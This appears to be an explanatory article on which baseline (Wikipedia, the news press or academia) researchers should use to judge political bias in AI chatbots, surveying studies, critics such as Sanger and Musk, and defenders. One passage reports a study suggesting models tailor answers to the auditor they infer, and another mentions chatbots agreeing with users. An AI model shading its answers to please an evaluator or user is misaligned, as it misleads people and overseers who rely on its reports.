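# Wikipedia, the News Media and Academia as Baselines for Judging Political Bias in AI

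## Why a judgment of political bias needs a baseline

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on one. People ask these chatbots political questions, so researchers, companies and politicians want to know whether the answers favour one side. To find out, they have to compare the answers with a baseline, and they often choose the online encyclopedia Wikipedia, the news media, or academia (universities and their research). Some critics say that all three lean left and so cannot serve as a neutral baseline. Defenders consider encyclopedias and professional journalism fair baselines because their editors check facts and weigh opposing views. Others want a definition of neutrality that does not depend on any institution.

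Most of the research is American, so "left" usually means Democratic and "right" Republican. A finding about Congress or an American newspaper may not apply in a country with other parties.

### Slant, bias and the zero point

A *baseline* is whatever a researcher measures a source's political bias against, such as another text, a group of people or a point on a scale. In *Ideological Segregation among Online Collaborators*, a study of Wikipedia, Greenstein, Gu and Zhu (2016) place each article on a line from −D at the Democratic end to R at the Republican end, with neutrality at 0. An article's *slant* is its position on that line, and its *bias* is the absolute value of its slant, or its distance from zero in either direction. An encyclopedia with one article at −0.3 and another at +0.3, for example, has an average slant of 0 but an average bias of 0.3. In ordinary usage, "bias" means a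 lean in some direction, which is closer to what these researchers call slant.

Both quantities depend on where zero lies, and researchers have to choose that point. Greenstein and Zhu's earlier study, *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, scored articles by their use of phrases that one party's members of Congress favour. Greenstein and Zhu set zero at the score of an article with no such phrases "for convenience", and noted that such an article might be balanced or might contain nothing to measure.

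A similar problem affects the Political Compass, an online quiz that places people on an economic left-right axis and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), researchers gave the quiz's statements to language models and reported how far each model landed from the origin, the point where the axes cross. The larger models mostly landed in the libertarian-left quarter. The researchers had designed the test so that a model that ignored the content of the statements would tend to land near the origin. A model with a score near zero could therefore have given moderate answers or answers that hardly depended on the statements.

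Averaging many opinions does not guarantee a neutral result. Greenstein and colleagues show this with a simple model in which opinions are spread evenly between −D and R, with 0 as neutral. Contributors arrive at random, and an article's slant is the mean of their contributions. As contributions accumulate, the slant settles at (R − D)/2, which is zero only if D and R are equal. If D is 1 and R is 0.8, the slant settles at −0.1, and adding more contributors does not bring it to zero.

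The truth can serve as the baseline for a question with a clear answer, such as the year in which a law passed. Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, studied disputes with no single right answer, where researchers cannot identify the truth any better than the disputants can. They therefore compared Wikipedia articles with *Encyclopædia Britannica* articles on the same topics. This method does not require researchers to judge who is right about a topic, but it also cannot show which encyclopedia, if either, is unbiased.

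*Neutrality* is the absence of bias. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define it as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that no AI system can fully achieve it, because moderate views are also a political position and staying out of a dispute tends to help whichever side is already stronger. They still think that a system can be more or less neutral and that developers should try to make it more so. If they are right about moderate views, someone always has to choose the zero point on a political scale, and they should explain their choice.

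### Wikipedia's rule and the sources behind it

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have worked since 2001 under a rule called the *neutral point of view*, or NPOV. It requires articles to represent all significant views in reliable published sources fairly and in proportion, without taking sides. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025), most of whose authors work for the foundation that hosts the site, found a page for the rule in 126 language editions. The paper divides the rule into tone and due weight. An editor gets the tone wrong by stating an opinion as a fact, or a fact as an opinion, as in "Scientists believe that the Earth is round." Due weight, which is harder to assess, means giving each view space according to its prominence in reliable sources. The article on the Earth can therefore leave out the belief that the Earth is flat, while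 a separate article describes that belief at length. The rule does not require editors to find a middle position between two camps.

The standard for reliability is therefore decisive. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, readers must be able to check that material comes from a published source with a reputation for accuracy. Academic and peer-reviewed work usually ranks highest on subjects such as history, medicine and science. Editors may also use university textbooks, books from respected publishers, mainstream magazines and reputable newspapers. Sources do not have to be neutral. A government statement that gives only the official view may still be a good source for what that view is.

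Wikipedia's neutrality is relative to a baseline made up largely of academia and the press. If those sources lean one way on a topic, an article that follows Wikipedia's neutrality rule exactly will lean with them and still count as neutral. Johnson and colleagues therefore ask researchers to distinguish between slant caused by editors' poor choice of sources and slant caused by news media that covered only part of the story. Wikipedia, the press and academia are also not three independent sources of evidence. When Wikipedia agrees with the newspapers it cites, their agreement is only weak evidence that either is neutral.

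Wikipedia's neutrality rule has changed over time. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and now criticises it, compares today's wording, which calls for covering views in proportion to their presence in reliable sources, with his own draft of January 2002, under which an article should not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". Suppose that nine in ten reliable sources on a dispute favour one side. An editor following the 2002 draft would set out both cases and endorse neither, while an editor following the present rule would give the majority view most of the space. Each article would be neutral by the standard its editor followed, but a reader who holds to the other standard may well call it biased.

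A dispute in November 2025 showed that the present rule can be read in two very different ways, as requiring an article to report the positions institutions take or as allowing it to state what editors judge the evidence to show. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) recounts that the article "Gaza genocide" described the genocide as a fact. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's other co-founder, said the article fell short of the site's neutrality standards and wanted it to report that various governments, organisations and legal bodies had applied the term or rejected it. Editors who had spent a great deal of time weighing the evidence objected, and one told him to show the work behind his view.

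In June 2026 a working group proposed a short common standard for all of Wikipedia's language editions, mainly to help the small ones. The proposed text, presented in *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (Risker, 2026), again ties articles to reliable published sources, and editors may not override it by consensus. One editor replied that there is no neutral point of view and that building consensus often ends in a vote.

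### How a language model is built

Companies build a language model in stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the developer collects a very large body of text, including websites, books, encyclopedias and news, and has the program repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word. After each prediction, a procedure slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, but it makes a poor assistant. The later stages, called *post-training*, shape how it answers. Developers train it on examples of good replies. They also ask people to compare pairs of replies and adjust the model towards the kind people prefer, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. A political lean can enter at any of these stages. Fisher and colleagues name both the training data and the people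 who give the feedback as sources of bias, which is usually unintended but sometimes deliberate.

### Training material, explanation and standard

Wikipedia, the press and academia play three easily confused roles in arguments about political bias in AI. They are *training material* when a developer uses their text to build a model. They are an *explanation* when someone says that a model leans left because it learned from them. They are a *standard* when someone compares a model's answers with them to decide whether it leans at all.

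Hardly anyone disputes that AI models are trained on Wikipedia, whose content Johnson and colleagues call a near-ubiquitous source for commercial models. The claim that this training explains a model's political lean is causal and needs more evidence. A model may have learned from all of Wikipedia but got its politics from the people who rated its replies. To attribute the lean to Wikipedia, one has to show, for instance, that it was there before post-training and that it changes when the training text changes.

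Even proof of where a model's political lean came from would not settle which baseline to judge it against. Two people can agree that a model got its lean from newspapers and academic journals and still disagree about whether the lean is a fault. One may think those publications are tilted and that the model has inherited their bias. The other may think they report the world about as well as anyone can, and so see the lean as accuracy and not count the model's distance from public opinion against it.

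Someone can also accept a standard without any claim about training. An examiner could hold a model's answers against a printed encyclopedia that no developer ever scanned. Several research groups borrow an institution's standard in this way:

- *Wikipedia's rule.* Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested whether models could spot edits that violate NPOV, and the models were right 64% of the time.
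- *The press.* In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had models write neutral summaries of 1,018 political news reports from centrist outlets, then checked whether the summaries were closer to left-leaning or to right-leaning coverage of the same events. Gemini's came out further right than GPT's by 0.005 on the study's measure, a very small gap, and another choice of outlets could move the point from which the study measures.
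- *Professional norms.* For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), researchers interviewed senior experts and drew up tests of neutrality that resemble the editorial rules of newsrooms and public agencies. They do not claim that these are the only or the best definitions.

Rejecting every institution as a standard is equally consistent with the facts about training. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) defines a neutral answer by how much groups with opposing views approve of it. This definition does not depend on any view about how Wikipedia affects the models being tested.

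The roles are logically separate, but they can interfere with each other in a measurement. Researchers increasingly use language models to judge other texts. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had models rate the neutrality of Wikipedia and of Grokipedia, an AI-written rival from Elon Musk's company xAI, under a definition modelled on NPOV. To check that the definition did not favour Wikipedia, the study repeated the ratings without it for 100 pairs of articles, and 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. This gives some reassurance about the wording of the instructions, but it is weaker evidence that the models are impartial, because models that learned from Wikipedia may have picked up its idea of neutrality and may apply it without being told to.

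### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher scores a model and three possible baselines on the same left-right scale, with negative numbers on the left. The model scores −0.2, an encyclopedia −0.3, a newspaper −0.1 and the midpoint of the national legislature 0. These numbers are invented. The researcher judges the model by subtracting the chosen baseline's score from the model's.

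| Baseline | Baseline's score | Model minus baseline | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | −0.3 | +0.1 | Leans right |
| Newspaper | −0.1 | −0.1 | Leans left |
| Midpoint of the legislature | 0 | −0.2 | Leans left, twice as far |

A researcher who averaged the encyclopedia and the newspaper would get a baseline of −0.2 and judge the model neutral. The model's answers are the same whichever baseline is used. The encyclopedia's own position, 0.3 to the left, is measured from the legislature, so a critic who rejects the encyclopedia as a baseline for that reason still has to explain why politicians should define the centre.

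The model is 0.1 to the right of the encyclopedia and 0.1 to the left of the newspaper, whichever baseline is chosen. But bias in the narrow sense, as distance from zero, depends on the baseline. Measured from the legislature, the newspaper (0.1) is less biased than the model (0.2), but measured from the encyclopedia, the newspaper (0.2) is more biased than the model (0.1). The same difficulty applies to the paired comparisons that Greenstein and Zhu make. Such a comparison can show that one encyclopedia has more Democratic slant than the other without a zero point, but not that it has more bias.

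Baselines also move. If an election shifts the legislature's midpoint to +0.1, the model goes from 0.2 to 0.3 left of centre even though its answers have not changed. Anyone who adopts the legislature as the standard has to accept that result, and the same applies to the encyclopedia whenever its editors rewrite it.

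## The view that left-leaning institutions cannot mark the neutral point

Critics who reject Wikipedia, the press and academia as baselines argue that a model agreeing with these institutions may simply have copied their lean to the left. David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, supplied early evidence for this view by testing ChatGPT in the weeks after its release. Larry Sanger and Elon Musk have made similar arguments about Wikipedia.

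### Rozado's tests of ChatGPT

For *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023), Rozado gave the chatbot 15 political orientation tests, 14 in English and one in Spanish. These tests place people on a scale based on their answers to political questions. Brookings, a Washington research institute, describes two of the best known. The Political Compass asks people how far they agree with 62 statements, on subjects from globalisation to abortion. The Pew Research Center's quiz has 16 questions and places people on a single line from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". Rozado typed in the questions and often asked ChatGPT to choose one of the listed answers, to push it towards taking a position.

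ChatGPT's answers came out left-leaning on 14 of the 15 tests and centrist on the other, the Nolan test. Rozado used the ChatGPT version of 9 January 2023 for every test except Pew's. That version refused to answer some of Pew's questions, so he used answers he had collected from the version of 15 December 2022. When he asked ChatGPT directly about its politics, it often replied that it had no political opinions and only tried to give neutral, factual information.

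The result describes a chatbot that OpenAI has long since replaced, and the scores changed even during those first weeks. In an early round, according to the technology site The Decoder, ChatGPT gave answers against the death penalty and free markets and in favour of abortion and higher taxes on the rich. By mid-December its answers had shifted towards the centre on two of the four tests Rozado was then using. In the larger January round, they were clearly on the left again. Rozado saw only mild variation when he repeated tests, but he ran them by hand, and OpenAI's usage limits kept him from repeating them often.

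He suggested that the explanation might lie in ChatGPT's training text, a very large body of internet text in which he expected mainstream news outlets, prestigious universities and social media platforms to dominate. He cited surveys and donation records as evidence that most professionals in these institutions lean left. He wrote that it was "conceivable" that their politics influenced the text they produced and, through it, the model. He did not mention Wikipedia. In a December 2022 blog post, which UnHerd quotes, he had called the training text "the most likely explanation".

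The paper is more cautious than the post and lists other possible causes. OpenAI's design choices or filters could have produced the lean, or the people who rated ChatGPT's replies could have, if they were unrepresentative of the public or worked from slanted instructions. Rozado could not tell these explanations apart because he could test only the finished product, after both pretraining and post-training.

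### What tests of newer models found

Later tests have mostly produced the same result as the first. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) describes several of them. In 2024, Rozado gave 11 tests to 24 models, and most answered left of centre. The same year, Yang and colleagues asked 43 models about the 2024 presidential race and found a Democratic preference in 76% of them. In 2025, Rozado ran four tests on newer models and again found them left of centre, with xAI's Grok-3 the closest to the middle. *The Hidden Bias* (2026) reports a left lean on the Political Compass in every model it covers.

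*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested models with role-play over several turns instead of a questionnaire. On its scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the average was not statistically different from zero. Results for Grok differ across evaluations, and some place it on the left with the other models.

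All these results depend on where a test's designers put the centre. Rozado himself has become more critical of the method. His *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, warned that orientation tests have calibration biases of their own and that a forced choice between fixed answers is unlike ordinary use of a chatbot. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) raises the possibility that a model may be adjusting its answers to please the kind of person it infers the examiner to be. If so, part of the measured lean comes from that inference, and training text accounts for less of it.

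### The argument in steps

The argument from inherited lean has three premises:

1. Most of the people who write for the news media, universities and Wikipedia lean left.
2. Their politics affects what they publish, so the text leans left too.
3. Language models learn from this text and take on its lean.

A model whose answers match these institutions has therefore probably copied their lean. The match is not evidence of neutrality, because a model that copied the institutions would agree with them even if they were biased. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests of current models, describing their apparent neutrality as "relative to a systematically shifted ideological baseline".

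The complaint about the baseline does not depend on the premise about training. That premise adds a reason to expect models and institutions to agree, and so to give their agreement little weight.

All three premises are empirical, and any of them could fail while the others hold. Surveys can show how journalists and professors vote, but a newsroom full of Democrats could still publish balanced reports if its editing rules work. Even if its reports lean, post-training could remove that lean from a model or add to it. According to the opinion article *How Chatbots became Political*, Rozado quickly turned OpenAI's finished GPT-3.5 Turbo model into two versions, one with left-wing views and one with right-wing views.

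That article also argues that technology companies aim for answers that political and media institutions will see as balanced, and that the results "do not lie at the center of our national politics". If so, these institutions influence models because developers use them as a standard, whatever text the models were trained on.

The argument also assumes that the institutions lean left because of bias and not because they know more, and no survey can test that assumption. Rozado responds by separating factual questions from questions of value. He thinks an AI system may say that vaccines do not cause autism, because the evidence supports that. He does not think it should take a side on whether abortion or the death penalty is morally justified, because evidence alone cannot settle those questions. The argument is hard to dismiss when it is restricted to questions of value, since knowing the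 crime statistics does not make a professor's moral view of executions the neutral one. But most political disputes involve both kinds of question. For example, people who argue about whether a country should admit more immigrants, which is a question of value, usually appeal to factual claims about whether immigration lowers wages.

### Sanger's case against "reliable sources"

Sanger declared Wikipedia's neutrality policy dead in a May 2020 essay, as Mind Matters (2021) reported. He has since set out his reasons at length in a series called *Nine Theses*. In one part, *Revive the original neutrality policy*, he asks whether Wikipedia has "made neutrality itself dependent on some prior notion of which sources are reliable".

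Sanger argues that a text can be neutral only with respect to some range of views, which he calls its scope. An encyclopedia of American politics can take the right to own guns for granted and discuss only its limits, but the same wording in an encyclopedia of British politics would be biased. Wikipedia's policy sets its scope with the words "significant views" and "reliable sources". People with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable, so editors who draw up a list of approved sources have largely decided what counts as neutral before anyone writes an article. He calls the resulting outlook GASP, for globalist, academic, secular and progressive.

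Sanger grants that no encyclopedia can cover every view, since "there are many cranks in the world", but he objects to where Wikipedia draws the line and offers many examples. The article on Yahweh describes an ancient Near Eastern god of weather and war and, he complains, omits the views of the many religious scholars who disagree. In June 2025 an article on the origin of the Covid-19 virus still stated that evidence did not support a laboratory leak, a theory that Sanger says mainstream scientists consider highly plausible. These examples show that some articles take sides, but because Sanger picked them, they cannot show how common the problem is or how far the whole encyclopedia leans.

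In an opinion article for a conservative magazine, the Washington Examiner's *What happened to Wikipedia's neutrality?* (2026), Sanger gives a history of the change:

- In 2005 editors introduced the policy on reliable sources and began to discourage "undue weight" for discredited ideas.
- By February 2009 they had decided that articles could call some theories "fringe" in Wikipedia's own voice.
- By August 2011 the policy warned against "false balance".
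- In July 2018 a table of "perennial sources" appeared, which summarises editors' verdicts on particular outlets.

Sanger writes that Wikipedia began restricting most conservative sources around the time the table appeared. One of his recent examples illustrates the argument from inherited lean. Wikipedia called the Republican Party "right-wing to far-right" and cited the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that surveys political scientists. If those scholars lean left, as Sanger asserts, their judgment has passed through a survey into Wikipedia, which AI developers use for training.

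Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, took up Sanger's argument in an October 2025 letter to the foundation that hosts Wikipedia. In the letter, published in the committee's *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia*, he pointed out that Wikipedia's source list rates CNN and MSNBC "generally reliable" but Fox News "generally unreliable" on politics and science. He connected this to AI by noting that every major language model has trained on Wikipedia. However, a fair list would also be uneven if outlets differ in accuracy, so uneven ratings alone don't prove bias. To prove it, a critic would have to find outlets with similar records of accuracy but different ratings.

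Sanger applies the complaint more broadly than Rozado does. Rozado defers to scientific evidence where it is clear, and so still relies on academia for facts. Sanger wants articles to stay neutral on divisive topics "even if one side is dominant in academia or mainstream media". In *Nine Theses*, he also proposes that Wikipedia allow competing articles on a topic, each written within a declared framework. Under that plan, Wikipedia would no longer offer a single baseline, and researchers would have to choose a framework before judging a model against it.

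### Musk's reasons for Grokipedia

Musk also objects to Wikipedia's sources. In January 2025 he complained that Wikipedia accepts "legacy media propaganda" as valid and so becomes an extension of it, according to the journalism magazine CJR's *The Right Takes Aim at Wikipedia* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that he has criticised the site for citing *The New York Times* and the public broadcaster NPR.

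Musk's other reason is the quality of the data used to train AI. In June 2025 he wrote that there is "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data" (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok to rewrite*). A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which a company builds its products. Musk planned to have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then to retrain Grok on the result.

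The idea for a rival encyclopedia came out of an exchange that autumn. The New York Sun's *Elon Musk Announces AI-Powered 'Grokipedia' To Challenge Left-Leaning Wikipedia* reported that the broadcaster Tucker Carlson's interview with Sanger prompted a post by David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. Sacks called Wikipedia "hopelessly biased", blamed left-wing activists among its editors, and said the problem was worse because AI developers now trusted the site as training material. Musk replied that xAI was building Grokipedia. Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk launches Grokipedia, his AI vision of Wikipedia* reported that the company launched it in late October 2025, after a delay that Musk said was needed to "purge out the propaganda".

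If models take on the lean of their training text, as Musk argues, then so does Grok, which writes Grokipedia. Yasseri (2025), in *Grokipedia*, makes this objection while agreeing with the critics that Wikipedia reflects the biases of the media and academia, and that models reproduce biases in their data. He therefore doubts that an encyclopedia written by such a model could avoid them. Even if xAI corrects the data or the model, as Musk can answer, someone there has to decide what counts as neutral, and that decision needs a baseline as much as Wikipedia's does.

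### The conservative press in 2026

Conservative outlets returned to the subject several times in 2026, partly because of Sanger's campaign. He had written an article for the scientific journal *Nature* criticising Wikipedia. By his account, the journal agreed to publish it and then declined, citing "insufficient evidence". The Washington Examiner column *Wikipedia and legacy media compete to out-bias each other* (2026) treated the episode as a sign that Wikipedia and the established press share the same bias.

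The column also argues that experts on subjects such as Covid-19 and global warming tend to agree partly because anyone who disagrees no longer counts as an expert. If institutions push dissenters out for their politics, the published record overstates how far experts agree, and a Wikipedia article that follows the rule of due weight will repeat the overstatement. But institutions also exclude people for poor work, and the column does not show that politics was the reason in either of its examples.

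In May 2026 Sanger started a group of editors called WikiProject Intellectual Diversity. By late June Wikipedia had indefinitely blocked him from editing, as the New York Post reported in *Left-leaning Wikipedia blocked founder from editing site* (2026). *Wikipedia Co-Founder Blocked From Editing Pages After Pushing for Intellectual Diversity* (Matthews, 2026), published on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, presented the block as punishment for trying to make the encyclopedia less biased. The block concerns the treatment of one editor and does not measure what the articles contain.

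In a November 2026 *City Journal* article listed in RealClearPolitics' *Wikipedia's War on Neutrality* (2026), Danielle Shapiro faulted a new history of Wikipedia for ignoring the site's "well-documented progressive bias". Sanger's opinion article and Cruz's letter both cite Rozado's 2024 study of the emotional tone of Wikipedia's wording as evidence of such bias, so they do not independently confirm each other.

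## The view that encyclopedias and professional journalism are a fair yardstick

People who defend Wikipedia and the professional press as baselines mostly accept that both have some slant. Taha Yasseri, who teaches technology and society at Trinity College Dublin, agrees, and also points to a bias unrelated to party, since some 80% to 90% of English Wikipedia's editors identify as male. He still defends Wikipedia as "imperfect but self-correcting" because of how its editors work. Other defenders appeal to expert knowledge, or compare chatbots with whatever people would have read instead.

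### Rules, sources and open dispute

Yasseri argues that bias does less harm where readers can see it and do something about it. Anyone can read a Wikipedia article's edit history, which records every change, and the talk page where editors argued about the wording. Editors also attach warnings to contested claims. Chatbots offer none of this, and Yasseri warns that their answers can create an "illusion of consensus", in which a confident tone hides how uncertain or divided opinion is. Bill Adair (2026), who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, draws a similar contrast in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*. He finds Grokipedia less transparent than Wikipedia, although he thinks it can add balance to some articles.

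Wikipedia's editors also have a procedure for settling disputes, described in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (Steinsson, 2023). When one editor changes an article and another objects, the old wording normally stays while they discuss it. If they cannot agree, they can take it to a noticeboard that many other editors read. A change usually needs about two-thirds of the votes, from people who show that they know the rules. Elected administrators and arbitrators can punish editors who keep fighting, but they mostly judge conduct and leave decisions about content to the community.

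There is some evidence that this works. Johnson and colleagues report that articles tend to become more moderate in tone as they receive more edits. An article with a strong slant attracts people who disagree with it, while its most partisan editors tend to leave and the rest write more cautiously. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) contrasts this directly with AI, arguing that a crowd of editors can correct what one editor misses, whereas a language model replaces the crowd with a single author. However, Greenstein and colleagues' model showed that the average view a crowd settles on may be off-centre.

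Newspapers have a weaker version of these safeguards. They name their reporters, print corrections and face rivals eager to point out mistakes, but their editors settle most arguments in private. Johnson and colleagues distinguish bias in how an outlet covers a story from bias in which stories it covers, and corrections don't address the second kind because they only fix errors in stories that ran.

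The main objection is that people can apply a good rule unevenly. The Anti-Defamation League's *Damage Done*, a follow-up to its earlier report on Wikipedia, complains that even the work of banned editors remains unreviewed a year later. Sanger calls consensus on Wikipedia an "institutional fiction" that hides legitimate dissent. Britta Gustafson, writing for the technology site Techdirt, defends the rules against recruiting allies from outside. She argues that private invitations select who takes part in a discussion and keep other editors from checking for conflicts of interest. Those rules are reasonable, but the critics' charge is about who gets punished under them. Testing that charge would require comparing how administrators treat the same conduct by editors with different politics.

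A comparison of Wikipedia's language editions is more damaging to the argument. Steinsson notes that the Croatian Wikipedia has the same core rules as the English one, yet its articles have lent credence to anti-LGBT rhetoric and false history. The rules alone therefore cannot guarantee a fair encyclopedia, so anyone who uses English Wikipedia as a baseline must also trust the judgment of the people who apply them.

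Outside scrutiny could help check that judgment, but it is also disputed. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, has issued guidance on how researchers should study Wikipedia's neutrality. Heather Ford (2025) objects to an institution setting limits for the people who should hold it to account, though she does not consider Wikipedia's lack of neutrality a failure.

### How editors came to exclude fringe claims

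Steinsson's study shows how much the reading of a rule can change. He examined the opening sections of 63 articles on English Wikipedia, covering topics that people have linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism. For each article he took a stable version from the end of each year, up to June 2020, and placed it in one of five categories:

1. The article treats the fringe view as normal and does not criticise it.
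2. It presents a live dispute, in which one side says one thing and the other side another.
3. It stresses the evidence against the fringe view but lets supporters reply, which Steinsson calls false balance.
4. It identifies the view as fringe, for example by citing a scientific consensus, but still gives it some space.
5. It states as fact that the view is wrong and explains why.

The articles moved towards the fifth category over time, and none moved the other way. Newer articles tended to start closer to it. The article on homeopathy once set out what advocates and critics said, but by 2020 its first line called homeopathy "a pseudoscientific system of alternative medicine".

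Steinsson argues this happened because one camp of editors won early and the other gradually left. The neutrality rule was vague enough to support both camps' readings. In 2005 and 2006, arbitrators ruled on long fights over climate change and pseudoscience, and they mainly sanctioned editors who wanted to give fringe views more room. Some of the losers broke the rules and were banned, some gave up, and others adapted. The winners stayed, gained experience and outnumbered their opponents in the next dispute. In 2017 editors voted to stop using the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, as a source for statements of fact, and over the next four years they did the same for 38 other sources. Earlier attempts had failed because enough editors opposed them, but many of those opponents had left by 2017.

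The choice of sources then affected the wording of articles. Suppose *The New York Times* calls a claim a conspiracy theory and the *New York Post* disagrees. Under the older practice, an article would report both descriptions and attribute each to its newspaper. Once editors had rated the *Times* reliable and the *Post* unreliable, the article could call the claim a conspiracy theory without qualification.

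Steinsson considers the result a much more reliable encyclopedia, which is hard to dispute on homeopathy. But his account also supports the critics. He describes the losing camp as more supportive of "conspiracy theories, pseudoscience, and conservatism", and the winning camp as liberal. If conservatives left along with the believers in homeopathy, articles on taxation or abortion lost dissenting editors too, and no scientific consensus can make up for that loss. One editor with about 65,000 edits, who had sharply reduced their editing, complained of "unequal treatment of editors based on politics". The 63 articles cannot show how far this affected ordinary political topics, because Steinsson chose them for their links to fringe claims. Greenstein and Zhu's studies are better evidence for that, because they measure Wikipedia's average slant and compare it with *Britannica*.

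### Expert consensus and the midpoint between parties

In a CNN interview that Wilmot recounts, Jimmy Wales gave a simple version of the argument from expertise, saying that a peer-reviewed medical paper carries more weight on Wikipedia than a claim in a tabloid. On a factual question, a text that follows the best evidence may end up much closer to one party's position than to the other's. Removing that difference would make the text less accurate.

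Suppose good evidence shows a tax cut will cost the government $100 billion. One party gives that figure, and the other says the cut will cost nothing. A chatbot that aims for the midpoint will say $50 billion, which neither the evidence nor the parties support. If the second party starts to claim the cut will raise $100 billion, the midpoint drops to zero. A party could thus change the "neutral" answer by making a more extreme claim, which is why a defender of encyclopedias might prefer expert judgment to the midpoint between the parties.

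The writer Dan Williams applies the argument to chatbots. According to the news site Hvylya, he calls them "a kind of anti-social media" because their answers lean heavily towards expert opinion. He sees advantages in this, since chatbots can answer people's particular questions patiently and without condescension. He also acknowledges, Hvylya reports, that expert opinion is often biased.

The argument covers only questions of fact, which Rozado separates from questions of value, and people do not always agree on which facts are settled. In the dispute over the article "Gaza genocide", Wales and the editors who opposed him all valued good sources but disagreed about what an article could say based on them.

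A baseline that follows expert opinion also changes with time. Suppose a chatbot's answer on homeopathy always falls into Steinsson's third category. It is more critical of homeopathy than an early Wikipedia article in the second category, but less critical than the 2020 article, which belongs in the fifth. Someone who trusts the experts can defend the change in baseline as the kind of revision a medical textbook undergoes, but only if new knowledge caused it. Steinsson concluded that changes in coverage by the news media and scientists could not account for the shift, and he attributed it mainly to a change in who was still editing Wikipedia.

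An examiner who uses Wikipedia should therefore say which version they used and why. Johnson and colleagues give similar advice about the choice of period, and note that Wikipedia's policies have become more stable in recent years. The policies may still change. *WMF to explore "common standards" for NPOV policies* (JPxG, Oltrepier and HaeB, 2025) reported the foundation's plan for a working group on shared neutrality standards, which led to the proposal of June 2026.

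### What people would otherwise read

One can ask whether chatbots are an improvement on what people would otherwise read or hear without settling whether any institution is neutral. A podcast episode listed on My Podcast Data was about how ChatGPT compares with ordinary voters, politicians and commentators for accuracy and bias. This is probably the most useful comparison for someone deciding whether to worry about people getting their politics from AI. Even a badly slanted newspaper can serve as the baseline here, because the claim is only that people would otherwise have read it.

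The comparison needs only a rough centre. Suppose a newspaper scores −0.4 on a left-right scale and a chatbot −0.2. Anyone who places the centre to the right of −0.3, the midpoint between the two scores, will find the chatbot closer to it and, in that sense, less biased. People who disagree about whether the centre is at −0.1 or +0.2 can therefore agree that the chatbot is less biased, while someone who places the centre to the left of −0.3 will conclude that the newspaper is.

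Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, directly compared the political slant of news articles with that of AI summaries. They had the AI tools in three web browsers summarise 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. A language model, GPT-5.2, then rated the articles and summaries for slant. Its ratings matched human ratings 80% of the time in a small check.

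The tools' summaries were less slanted than the originals for 28.3% of the left-leaning articles and 33.3% of the right-leaning ones. The tools seldom added slant to articles rated neutral, 94.7% of which got neutral summaries.

The results were less even for attitudes to the parties. The tools toned down 41.2% of the 835 articles favourable to Republicans, but only 22.6% of the 4,203 articles hostile to them. For Democrats the two rates were almost equal. The original texts included about five articles hostile to Republicans for every favourable one. In the summaries the ratio rose to between six and seven to one, leaving aside the few neutral articles whose summaries took a side. The summaries were therefore less partisan overall, but the partisan writing that remained was more lopsided. Xia and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how the original articles expressed their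 views. They also point out that readers can learn from a journalist's tone how important or urgent an event is, so toning down an article does not always improve it.

This is good evidence about summaries, but it offers little evidence of how a chatbot will answer when asked for its view of a policy. John Burn-Murdoch looked at conversations in a *Financial Times* analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. Using tens of thousands of survey responses, he found that all the chatbots he tested moved people away from extreme positions and towards moderate ones closer to those of experts. Hvylya reports that Grok pulled people towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them about as strongly towards the centre-left. An article in UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" by the standards of social science. Burn-Murdoch had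 said that his results held after he allowed for chatbots' tendency to agree with their users.

Even if he is right, whether a chatbot has a biasing effect depends on the user. Grok moves most people to the right, but it moves a committed conservative towards the centre. Similarly, a chatbot slightly left of centre may moderate the views of someone who reads only left-wing websites and slant those of someone who reads a balanced newspaper. An average over all users would hide these differences, and nobody knows exactly what each user would have read without the chatbot.

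A chatbot could be less slanted than any one newspaper and still push far more people in the same direction. Newspapers lean in different directions, so a reader can compare them. Dylan Matthews argues in *Pro-social media* that language models tend to converge on one view of reality because developers train them on very similar text. He contrasts this with media that split people's sense of what is true. But if the models share a small slant, people will encounter it even if they consult several of them.

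## The view that neutrality must be defined without any institution

Critics and defenders of Wikipedia and the press disagree about whether those institutions are neutral enough to judge a model by. Other researchers hold that no institution or average of opinion is neutral by default. They argue that anyone who calls a model neutral or biased must first define neutrality, and in terms that people can apply without trusting an encyclopedia, a newspaper or a university.

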